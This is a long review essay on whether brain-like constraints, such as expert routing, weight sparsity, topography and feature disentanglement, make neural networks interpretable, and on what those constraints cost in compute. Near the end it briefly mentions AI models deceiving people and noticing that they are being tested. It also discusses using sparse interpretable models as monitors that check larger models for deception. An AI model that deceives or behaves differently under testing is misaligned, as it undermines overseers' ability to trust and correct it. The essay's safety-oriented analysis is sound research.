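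Herbst and colleagues and the *RouterInterp* team agree that experts' specialisation is narrow, but they differ on whether an expert usually has one speciality or several. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this. The extent of specialisation is still unclear, so *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, also from ICML 2026, introduces an index to measure it.

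Both accounts fit the Command A+ result. A family of 16 experts chosen for mathematics would contain many narrow skills, and other subjects would use some of them. Removing the family would then damage mathematics most but also damage general reasoning, which is roughly what happened. Researchers could test this idea by predicting which narrow skill will disappear when they remove a single expert, then removing it.

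Narrow experts give a reader more precise labels, but many more of them. Command A+ uses eight routed experts in each of its 32 layers, so a full explanation of how it processes one token could involve up to 256 choices of expert, and each chosen expert is itself a dense network.

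## Whether brain-like representations are readable or human-like

Expert modules in large models may each perform several unrelated functions, and many neurons in the brain certainly do. This mixed selectivity, which the spatially embedded networks also developed, is a reason to doubt that a network becomes easier to interpret as it becomes more like a brain.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

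A well-known example comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and short-term memory. Two monkeys saw two objects in turn and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they had to recognise the sequence, and in others they had to recall it. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 combinations. Most of the 237 recorded neurons responded to at least one of these variables, and many responded to particular combinations. One neuron responded mostly when either of two objects came second in the recall task, after one particular first object.

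The researchers then added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished the two tasks, which means that labelling the neurons one at a time by their average responses would have missed the task. A simple classifier that used all the neurons together could still identify, later in the trial, which task the monkey was doing.

Mixing makes a neural code hard for a person to describe, but it seems to be useful to the brain because it makes the code easy for the next neuron to use. Suppose a neuron should fire when exactly one of two objects is present, and let a and b be 1 if an object is present and 0 if it is absent. No threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can do this. If another neuron fires only when both objects are present, its activity is ab, and the sum a + b − 2ab is 1 in exactly the right cases. With enough mixed neurons like those in the monkeys, a simple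 readout could sort the 24 combinations into two groups in nearly all of the 2²⁴ possible ways. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable allowed fewer than 2⁸. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number of possible groupings dropped sharply, although the neurons still carried the identity of both objects.

It is still unclear how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited mixing in two areas involved in cognitive tasks, one of them prefrontal. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes some prefrontal neurons that encode only a number or a decision, alongside mixed ones. Some neurons deep in the human temporal lobe respond selectively to one particular person or object in several formats.

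In vision, the brain's representations seem to become harder to read at deeper stages of processing. According to Wang and Ponce, in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to simple features in well-understood ways, but responses in higher areas can't be explained in the same way. Some signals in higher areas are still easy to name. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that about 41% of the recording channels in one area tracked a direction in the features of an artificial image network, and one of these directions ran from natural to artificial objects. The brain therefore contains both readable and unreadable codes, and the term "brain-like" doesn't specify which a constraint will produce.

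### Neuroscience methods on a fully known chip

Even if every part had a clear role, people might lack the methods to find it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a processor that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated its 3,510 transistors (the switches that do its computing) while it started up three video games.

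They first removed transistors one at a time, as in an ablation test. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These transistors carry out simple general functions, such as adding, but a careless reader might conclude from the results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

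Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. They checked five of these against the known design, and none was directly involved in setting the brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but they didn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

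This gives reason to doubt that sparse wiring and modules are enough to make a network understandable, because the chip has both. Each transistor has three terminals, and the main modules occupy separate areas. Jonas and Kording could also record and alter everything in their simulated chip, which weakens the common reply that artificial networks are different because researchers have complete access to them but not to brains.

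A better reply is that interpretability researchers can choose what the network is doing when they study it. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. Gao and colleagues' narrow coding tasks come close to this, and their description of the bracket circuit correctly predicted new errors. Engineers can read the chip, but they use concepts such as "register" and "adder" that nobody extracted from the recordings. A constrained network might likewise be simple enough to understand but remain opaque until somebody thinks of the right concepts.

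Separating functions in space can also be useful even if it doesn't make a system readable. Doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating one part of the brain, even if they don't know how that part computes. Seet and colleagues call this controllability and regard it as weaker than interpretability but easier to achieve. The face patch in Topo-Omni is an example in an AI system, since researchers could switch face recognition on and off without tracing how it works.

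### Axes that brains and networks share

One argument for studying single neurons is more hopeful. A layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them but leaves the distances between points unchanged. If the brain's axes were arbitrary, neurons in different brains would match one another no better than these rotated mixtures do.

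Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that the axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks of different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The axes are therefore not arbitrary, and the researchers call them privileged. They also found that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the wiring needed to connect to later stages, which links the axes to the limits that brain-like training imposes.

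de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models. For each unit in a target system, they found the most strongly correlated unit in a model, then measured the correlation again on sentences they hadn't used to choose the pair. The targets included other language models and voxels, the small blocks of tissue that make up a brain scan, from people's language networks.

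| Target | Correlation with the model's own units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small, but rotation weakened the match with the brain for all 12 models in both sets of scans. Even at the higher correlation, a single unit accounts for only about half a per cent of the variation in a voxel. Scans are noisy and each voxel contains a great many neurons, so this doesn't tell us how well the model's units would match individual neurons. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did much better than the models' own units, so they call the axes partially canonical.

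An axis can recur across systems without meaning anything to a person, because two networks might learn the same strange mixture of features. De Varda and colleagues tested for meaning separately, using word forms, grammar, word categories, and ratings of how words relate to the senses and emotions. The models' own units matched all of these features better than rotated units did. This justifies looking at individual units, even though many of them are polysemantic. The result also fits Zhou and Klindt's finding that more readable neurons tend to have closer counterparts in other networks.

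### Why axes might be shared

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. A ReLU's output bends at zero, where it changes from flat to rising. Suppose a neuron in one network computes ReLU(s₁) and a neuron in another computes ReLU(s₁ + s₂). The first neuron's output bends where s₁ = 0 and the second's where s₁ + s₂ = 0. A linear translation between the networks can rescale and combine outputs, but it can't move a bend. So if such a translation works perfectly both before and after the ReLUs, every neuron whose bend affects the next layer must have a partner in the other network that is identical except for scale.

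Yamins and Nayebi turn this into a lower limit on the share of neurons that match:

share of matching neurons ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m is the smallest number of neurons whose bends a network of that design can use and still perform the task to a given standard. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task requires at least 800 of them, at least 80% must match. The guarantee is strong when the task is hard and the network has few neurons to spare. It is weak when the network has many more neurons than it needs, which may be one reason language models only partly share their axes.

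*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether shared axes help performance. The researchers trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate at every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This shows that the choice of axes matters, but both groups had an unusual goal, so the gap could exist because avoiding good axes hurt accuracy, not because matching them improved it.

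Neither explanation requires a limit on energy use or a penalty on long connections, since an ordinary ReLU and a demanding task may be enough. This supports the rival view that capable networks come to resemble brains without sharing the brain's physical limits. If ordinary training already gives networks some of the brain's axes, a constraint makes them more brain-like only if it produces a closer match than ordinary training does.

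### Whether constrained networks behave more like people

A network whose representations people can't read might still represent the world as they do. The main behavioural test of a brain-like constraint comes from the all-topographic network, which Zejin Lu and colleagues introduced in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2025). Ordinary image networks reuse the same weights at every position, so they process an object near the edge of an image much like one in the middle. Lu and colleagues gave each unit its own weights and trained the network to keep the weights of neighbouring units similar.

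They then measured how well people recognise objects at different places in their field of view. People do better in some places than others, and the all-topographic network reproduced this pattern significantly better than control networks did.

However, the choice of measure favours the new design. A network that reuses the same weights everywhere can hardly have strong preferences for particular positions, so separate weights alone could improve the match. Testing whether topography contributes requires a comparison with a network that has separate weights but no reward for similar neighbours. Separate weights also make learning harder, because the network has to learn to detect the same edge again at every position. The test concerns the positions at which people recognise objects well, which is a narrow part of human vision, so a network could pass it and still confuse objects that no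 person would.

The evidence from language is weaker, since Topoformer's match with brain scans neither depended on topography nor made its representation readable.

### How superposition hides similarity

Most comparisons with the brain rely on a similarity score, and superposition can lower the score of two systems that represent the same things. In an example from *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025), one network has a separate neuron for each feature, while a neuron in another mixes three features equally. If the features are uncorrelated, that neuron's correlation with its best match is only 1/√3, or about 0.58. The score can also be low when both networks mix features to the same degree. If one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the best-matching neurons have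 a correlation of only 0.5.

Measures that compare whole layers have the same weakness. A common one, representational similarity analysis, checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated its expected score for two networks that squeeze the same n features into m neurons through unrelated random mixtures. The result is roughly

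score ≈ m / (m + n)

Two networks with 100 neurons each and the same 1,000 features score about 0.09. Two networks with 500 neurons each that share only half of their 1,000 features score about 0.17, which is half of 500/1,500. The second pair scores higher despite sharing fewer features because its features are less compressed. Neither pair has to lose information, since a decoder can recover the features if few enough are active at once.

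One remedy is to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder before comparing the systems. Longon and colleagues tried this on pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting points. Separation improved the match in both a middle and a deep layer of a vision transformer. In ResNet50, it improved the match in a deep layer but worsened it in a middle layer. They then used the separated features to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. The predictions improved by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in one person, with similar patterns in three others. However, Longon and colleagues caution that the autoencoder may have built useful new features instead of recovering ones the network already had.

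Liu, Issa and colleagues found that separated features usually predicted another vision model's activity better than raw activity did. But they trained the two models' autoencoders together, each partly to reconstruct the other model's activity, so some of the improvement may come from that training. They did not test this on brain recordings.

Given these results, a higher similarity score may not show that a constraint has made a network more brain-like. If the constraint reduces superposition, the score could rise even though the network represents the same features as its dense control. A fair comparison would first separate the features in both networks.

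Similarity scores can also be too high. If every animal in a set of test photographs stands on grass, a network that detects fur and one that detects grass will group the photographs the same way. *Representation Biases* adds that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, and that simple features often dominate the activity. A similarity score may therefore mostly reflect the dominant features and miss others the network uses.

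### Training on human similarity judgements

Researchers can train a network directly to represent things as people do, as Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). People organise concepts in levels, so that a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, but vision models capture some of these levels poorly. The researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, then fine-tuned several existing vision models to match the structure of the teacher's representations.

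The fine-tuned models predicted people's judgements more accurately, for both broad categories and fine distinctions, and better reflected how uncertain people were. They also generalised better on a range of standard machine-learning tasks and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is much stronger evidence of a match with human similarity judgements than any brain-like constraint has produced so far, which is unsurprising because the models were trained on such judgements.

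It does little to make individual neurons readable, for a reason that follows from the mathematics of the task. A standard model of the odd-one-out choice gives each pair of objects a similarity s, found by multiplying the two objects' activities neuron by neuron and adding up the results. The probability that k is the odd one out is then

exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

If a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with a car, the model picks the car 79% of the time.

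Rotating the axes doesn't change any of these similarities. For example, the activities (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 2. Rotated by 45 degrees, they become (√2, √2) and (0, √2), and their similarity is still 2. An objective based on these similarities therefore gives the same score to a network with one concept per neuron and to a rotated version that thoroughly mixes the concepts. The objective also leaves the connections dense. A person may find it easier to predict which objects the fine-tuned model will treat as alike, but working out how it does so will be just as hard. Combining this training with a limit on activity might produce both human-like similarities and readable neurons.

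### Human-like concepts and human values

Muttenthaler and colleagues call their models "human-aligned", and in this field "aligned" means having similar representations. In AI safety, it usually means pursuing goals people would endorse. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes researchers measuring representational alignment between speakers of different languages, between listeners from different musical cultures, and between humans and other primates. A monkey's visual cortex can closely resemble a human's without the monkey sharing human values.

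People with nearly identical concepts can want very different things. A fraudster, for example, needs to understand what "trust" means to the victim. Similarly, a model could agree with people about which objects are weapons and which situations are dangerous, then use that knowledge to cause harm or prevent it. Human-like concepts could still help with safety, because a model that groups things as people do is more likely to interpret an instruction such as "don't damage anything valuable" as intended. Whether it follows the instruction depends on its goals, which similarity judgements and the brain-like constraints don't specify.

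## What the constraints cost in capability and when that is acceptable

Most brain-like constraints make a network at least slightly worse at its task, and some greatly increase the computation it needs. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. This rough figure comes from small models and unoptimised code, so an important question is how much of the extra computation better engineering could remove.

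### Less freedom and harder training

A sparse network is a dense network in which most weights are zero, so for a given number of neurons, the best dense network fits its training data at least as well as the best sparse one. Penalties have a similar effect, because the parameters that minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty usually don't minimise the prediction loss alone. How much prediction suffers depends on the strength of the penalty. *TopoLM* reports choosing the weight on its spatial loss after an extensive search, in which lower values produced too little topography and higher ones harmed performance.

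Giving up superposition also takes much more computation. If features can't share neurons, the network needs more neurons, and making every layer 10 times as wide makes each table of weights 100 times as large. At 32 times the width, each table is about 1,000 times as large. A sparse model can keep the same number of nonzero weights as it widens, but a computer that also processes the zeros still does 100 or 1,000 times the work. This arithmetic shows how a penalty of the size Gao and colleagues estimate can arise, though they don't derive their estimate this way.

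Sparse models are also harder to train. Many of their neurons die, meaning they stop contributing to the output but still use computation. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues kept at least four nonzero weights on each neuron, but this rule worsened the model's predictions and may have preserved useless neurons.

They also believe their method searches inefficiently for the best weights to keep. The program resets all but the largest weights after every step, so a missing connection that would need ten small adjustments to become useful will probably be reset after the first.

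Nobody yet knows the best way to train these models. The team found a bug that made some parts of the model go abruptly from dense to sparse, but they left it in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

A missing connection in a brain takes no energy or space, but a chip designed for dense matrix multiplication processes a zero like any other number unless the program can skip it. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its tensor cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers at once, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into these blocks, so a program that skips the zeros usually has to use the slower units.

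If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, skipping the zeros removes 99.9% of the multiplications, but the rest run on processing units that are about 16 times slower. The speed-up is therefore at most about 60-fold. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, it is at most about sixfold, and collecting the scattered weights from memory takes extra time. Gao and colleagues found that using the slower units saved time only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

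Some chips can also skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with at least two in every group of four weights. This at most doubles the speed, and the team generally gained less.

Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. Each layer needs three large multiplications: one to calculate its output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to adjust the weights. The last multiplies two dense matrices even when the weights are sparse. Even if the other two took no time, training would be only about three times as fast. The training algorithm also keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and discarding most of these averages made the models noticeably worse. Starting with a dense model helps training but requires more computation.

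Gao and colleagues think research could solve many of these problems, and they kept their code easy to change rather than making it fast. But they don't expect sparse models to match dense ones in efficiency, even on specially designed chips. Such a chip would need wiring that could carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic.

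### What researchers hold equal

A constraint can look free or ruinous depending on how researchers match the two models. The results for weight-sparse transformers show how much the choice matters:

| What the two models share | Result |
|---|---|
| Total number of weights, including zeros | The sparser model predicts worse but has smaller circuits |
| Number of nonzero weights | The wider, sparser model predicts better and has smaller circuits |
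| Pretraining loss | The sparse model's circuits have about one-sixteenth as many edges |
| Computation | The dense model is far more capable |

Matching the models by loss works well for comparing how easy they are to understand, because it prevents a model from seeming simpler just because it has learned less. It also seems reasonably fair for these models, since Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models did poorly on largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But it doesn't show how much capability is lost at equal computation, which someone deciding which model to build with a fixed budget needs to know.

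Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, so they tend to perform worse than a dense model with the same total number of weights but better than one that uses the same amount of computation.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

To compare a small rise in loss with a hundredfold rise in computation, we need to put them in the same units. Early scaling studies found that a language model's pretraining loss L falls slowly as its training compute C rises, roughly as

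L ∝ C^(−0.05)

TopoLM's loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for its non-topographic twin. The ratio is 1.037, so the compute penalty is

(3.075 / 2.966)^(1/0.05) = 1.037²⁰ ≈ 2.1

A dense model could therefore have reached TopoLM's loss with about half the compute. By the same formula, a 100-fold compute penalty would make a model's loss about 26% higher than that of a dense model trained with equal compute, and a 1,000-fold penalty would make it about 41% higher.

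TopoLM's estimated penalty depends on the exponent. It is 2.5-fold with an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05, and 1.7-fold with 0.07. The formula also implies that loss could fall to zero, though no model can predict text perfectly. If 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable and the rest falls as C^(−0.15), the penalty would be about 1.7-fold. The formula also assumes that model size and data grow together, whereas both of these models had the same size and a fixed collection of text. It leaves out the computation needed to calculate the spatial loss.

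Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. TopoLM did worse than its twin on grammar but better on GLUE. In larger models, reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly affect capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A constraint might make this later training more or less effective, and a conversion based on pretraining loss would not capture either effect.

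### Converting compute into years

A compute penalty puts a constrained model behind the best dense models by a certain amount of time. If effective training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay is

years = log(penalty) / log(g)

Effective compute combines the amount of compute companies use with improvements in how efficiently they use it. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the compute used to train leading models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 16.

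More recent evidence is mixed. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though this measures sales, not the size of training runs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year if the two gains multiply. Multiplying this by the growth in chip sales gives a g of about 5.

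At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. Even a 16-fold gain would make g about 85 if raw compute also grew 5.3-fold.

| Compute penalty | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 16 | Delay if g = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
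| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |

The middle column is a reasonable but very uncertain working estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter some estimates of efficiency gains almost tenfold.

OpenAI's records show how unstable the rate can be. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. With losses now a little above 0.7, the exponent of −0.05 would imply that effective compute grew less than twofold a year at the earlier rate and more than 50-fold a year at the recent one.

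But that exponent may not suit code, and the recent rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. OpenAI's models still improved during those two years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning models and other training after pretraining.

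The delays also rest on the assumption that constrained models benefit from every improvement made for dense ones. That is plausible for better data, the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments, but less so for changes to a model's design. The penalty might also change with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help small models little and large ones much more. Some constraints could likewise work better in larger models, while others could carry a larger penalty. The table also covers only training, which happens once, whereas a company would pay the extra cost of running a weight-sparse model every time someone used it.

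### Competition and common limits

The most pessimistic view is that competition will keep companies from adopting any constraint with a sizeable compute penalty. If the penalty were 100-fold, a rival could match a company's constrained model with 1% of the training compute, or use the same amount to build a much more capable model. Gao and colleagues largely accept this for their own method, and say in their announcement that anyone on their team is unlikely ever to use it to pretrain frontier models directly. Even TopoLM's twofold penalty, equivalent to a delay of perhaps three months, could be hard to justify to a company that measures its lead in months.

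Competition also affects what companies publish. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes hesitating to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they would show competitors where the company stood. OpenAI published them anyway, so competitive pressure doesn't always prevent openness, but releasing a graph takes far fewer resources than training a model with 100 times the compute.

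An agreement between companies could change whether reduced capability is acceptable. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the safety standards that AI companies had agreed with the White House to develop.

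If every company had to stop training at the same loss, a constrained model could predict text as well as a dense one, though it would cost more. Companies would also have a commercial reason to pay for interpretability, since understanding their models better would allow them to go past the limit.

But companies could still compete under a limit on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Companies might respond to a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores,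 with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A company with a costly constrained model could still lose to rivals with better reinforcement learning.

Companies would also need to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 300 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 3 per token, and the one that splits it into 150 has a loss of 2. Any agreement would have to correct for this difference to treat constrained and dense models from different companies fairly.

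### Uses that might justify the price

A constrained model can be useful even if it is less capable than the best general-purpose models. In a narrow, high-stakes job, a small model may be accurate enough, and finding a hidden flaw may matter more than a slightly better score. In one small example, the diagram of the distance-penalised Pong agent showed that the agent relied on its opponent's position.

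This argument works only if people can really understand the resulting model. Weight-sparse models don't yet meet that standard, since most of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled failed the strictest test they used. Someone could pay 100 times as much for such a model and still be unable to rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexplained part.

An interpretable model might also monitor a larger one, for instance by checking its outputs for signs of deception. Suppose a dense model could do this at 1/10,000 of the main model's running cost. An equally capable sparse model that cost 1,000 times as much to run as the dense one would add 10% to the main model's running cost, which a company might well accept. If the job needed a dense model costing 1/100 as much as the main model, the sparse equivalent would cost ten times as much as the main model. Sparse monitors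 therefore make sense only where a fairly weak model can detect the problem.

Gao and colleagues most emphasise the use of these models in research. They would like to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use it to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger models. There may now be enough compute to do this. Even if g, the yearly growth factor, is 5, a 1,000-fold penalty amounts to 4.3 years of progress, and GPT-3 is now six years old.

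The bigger obstacle is that Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Developers could spend a large budget once on a research model without also paying to serve it to millions of users. The model's value would depend on whether dense models use similar mechanisms.

### Constraints that save computation

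More optimistically, some constraints may bring benefits that offset any loss in capability. Mixture-of-experts models and the sparsely active sgatlin design both use computation more efficiently than standard dense models, and both show some signs of being easier to interpret. A company that doesn't care about interpretability could still adopt such designs for their efficiency.

The kind of sparsity that has produced the smallest circuits runs inefficiently on chips, which are better suited to other kinds. Skipping a whole expert saves a lot of computation because its weights form large blocks, but each expert that does run is still a dense network whose neurons may be hard to trace. Weight-sparse models have few connections to trace, but chips process their scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues made a similar trade-off by using unusually small attention heads because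 these seemed to have clearer meanings, even though they run less efficiently.

Gao and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by making the weights inside each expert sparse. Each token would use only some of the experts, so the model could have more nonzero weights without using them all at once. They suggest that this might reduce both superposition and compute. If so, the compute saved by skipping experts could partly offset the inefficiency of scattered zeros, but they have not yet published a model that tests the idea.

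## Whether the gains can reach the largest models

Gao and colleagues have kept weight-sparse models interpretable only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Command A+, whose experts do not divide cleanly by subject, has 218 billion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights. Softmax linear units have been used in models with up to about 50 billion parameters, and topographic training in models with up to about 3 billion, but neither method makes the connections sparse.

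Gao and colleagues think the compute penalty will make it infeasible to train a leading model under their constraint, or to use the method to interpret an existing one completely. They also expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, because the method explains a behaviour in terms of single neurons and channels. People might need AI models to read circuits of that size. Commenting on their announcement, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

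Their other proposals use sparse models to learn about dense ones.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

A researcher can train a sparse model alongside a trained dense model so that their computations match at every layer, then interpret the sparse model as a stand-in for the dense one. Gao and colleagues link the models with bridges, which translate between the two residual streams before each attention layer and each feedforward layer. A bridge's encoder turns the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse. Both multiply the activity by a matrix of weights, and the encoder then keeps only the values furthest from zero. A bridge is therefore a sparse autoencoder whose middle layer has to match the sparse model's activity.

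The sparse model still has to predict text, so its ordinary pretraining loss stays in place. Gao and colleagues add three terms to it. The first penalises bad translation:

translation loss = Σ [error(fᵢ(Dᵢ), Sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(Sᵢ), Dᵢ)]

Dᵢ and Sᵢ are the dense and sparse activity at point i, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the encoder and decoder there. The error is the squared difference, scaled to the size of the activity.

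Accurate translation is not enough, because even a tiny signal can decide the output. The remaining two terms therefore test hybrid models. In one kind of hybrid, the dense model runs up to point i, the encoder translates its activity, and the sparse model runs the rest. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Each term adds up the KL divergence between the hybrids' predictions and those of the original dense model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. If the dense model gives a single quotation mark 90% and a double one 10%, and a hybrid gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

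A four-layer model has four attention layers and four feedforward layers. Each can come from either the sparse model or the dense one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ideally all of them would work, but the loss covers only those that switch models once, which Gao and colleagues treat as a first approximation.

### Steering a dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. At each token, the change to the dense model's activity was

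s × (a′ − a) × r

Here a is the channel's activity on the actual prompt, and a′ is its activity on a contrasting prompt. The channel's row in the bridge, r, gives the matching direction in the dense model, after a correction for the two models' different scales. The strength s ranges from 0 (no change) to 1.

The first test used the string-closing task. In a four-layer sparse model bridged to a four-layer dense one, a channel entering the last attention layer encoded whether the quotation mark was single or double. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark and pushed this channel towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

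The result was weaker when Gao and colleagues tried to make the model choose a colon instead of a new line. In Python, a colon follows "while True" and a new line follows "return True". In a second sparse model bridged to the same dense one, a channel entering the last feedforward layer was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. As they pushed the channel towards its "while True" value on a "return True" line, a colon became more likely, but the increase was less steep than in the first test. They interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

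Both tests show that a bridge can carry a recognisable feature from one model to the other, but they are much weaker evidence that the two models compute the feature in the same way. A researcher could steer the dense model without the sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activity on one prompt from its activity on the other. The bridges also make the models agree only between layers, so the dense model might do something different inside each layer. A better test would be to find a flaw in the sparse circuit and then look for it in the dense model. This worked for long nested lists, in models that had no bridges between them.

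A bridge doesn't remove the compute penalty either. A sparse model that can stand in for a dense model on all text has to be about as capable, so it needs far more compute to train and run than the dense model does.

### Looking for recurring mechanisms

Gao and colleagues hope to build research models at the level of GPT-3. These would help researchers understand larger models only if sparse and dense models of all sizes share circuit motifs, which are small, recurring patterns of computation. The string-closing circuit contains a plausible motif, in which one neuron marks where something is and another records what it is. Someone who knew this pattern could search for it in a large dense model instead of starting from scratch.

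The evidence for shared motifs is so far indirect. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly and make the same mistake on long lists. Sparse training could also produce motifs of its own, because a neuron with a few dozen connections may have to compute something differently from one with thousands. Bridging each sparse model to a dense one would help check this. Gao and colleagues suggest using such pairs to study superposition and interference weights, since a researcher could see which of the dense model's connections have no counterpart in the sparse model.

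A GPT-3-level model also can't contain mechanisms for abilities it lacks. Studying one might show how a language model recalls a fact or tracks who is speaking, but probably not how a current model carries out a day-long software project or notices that someone is testing it.

### Explaining only the behaviours that matter most

A company could save compute by trying to understand only some of a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deceiving someone, refusing a request or pursuing a goal. The result might support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

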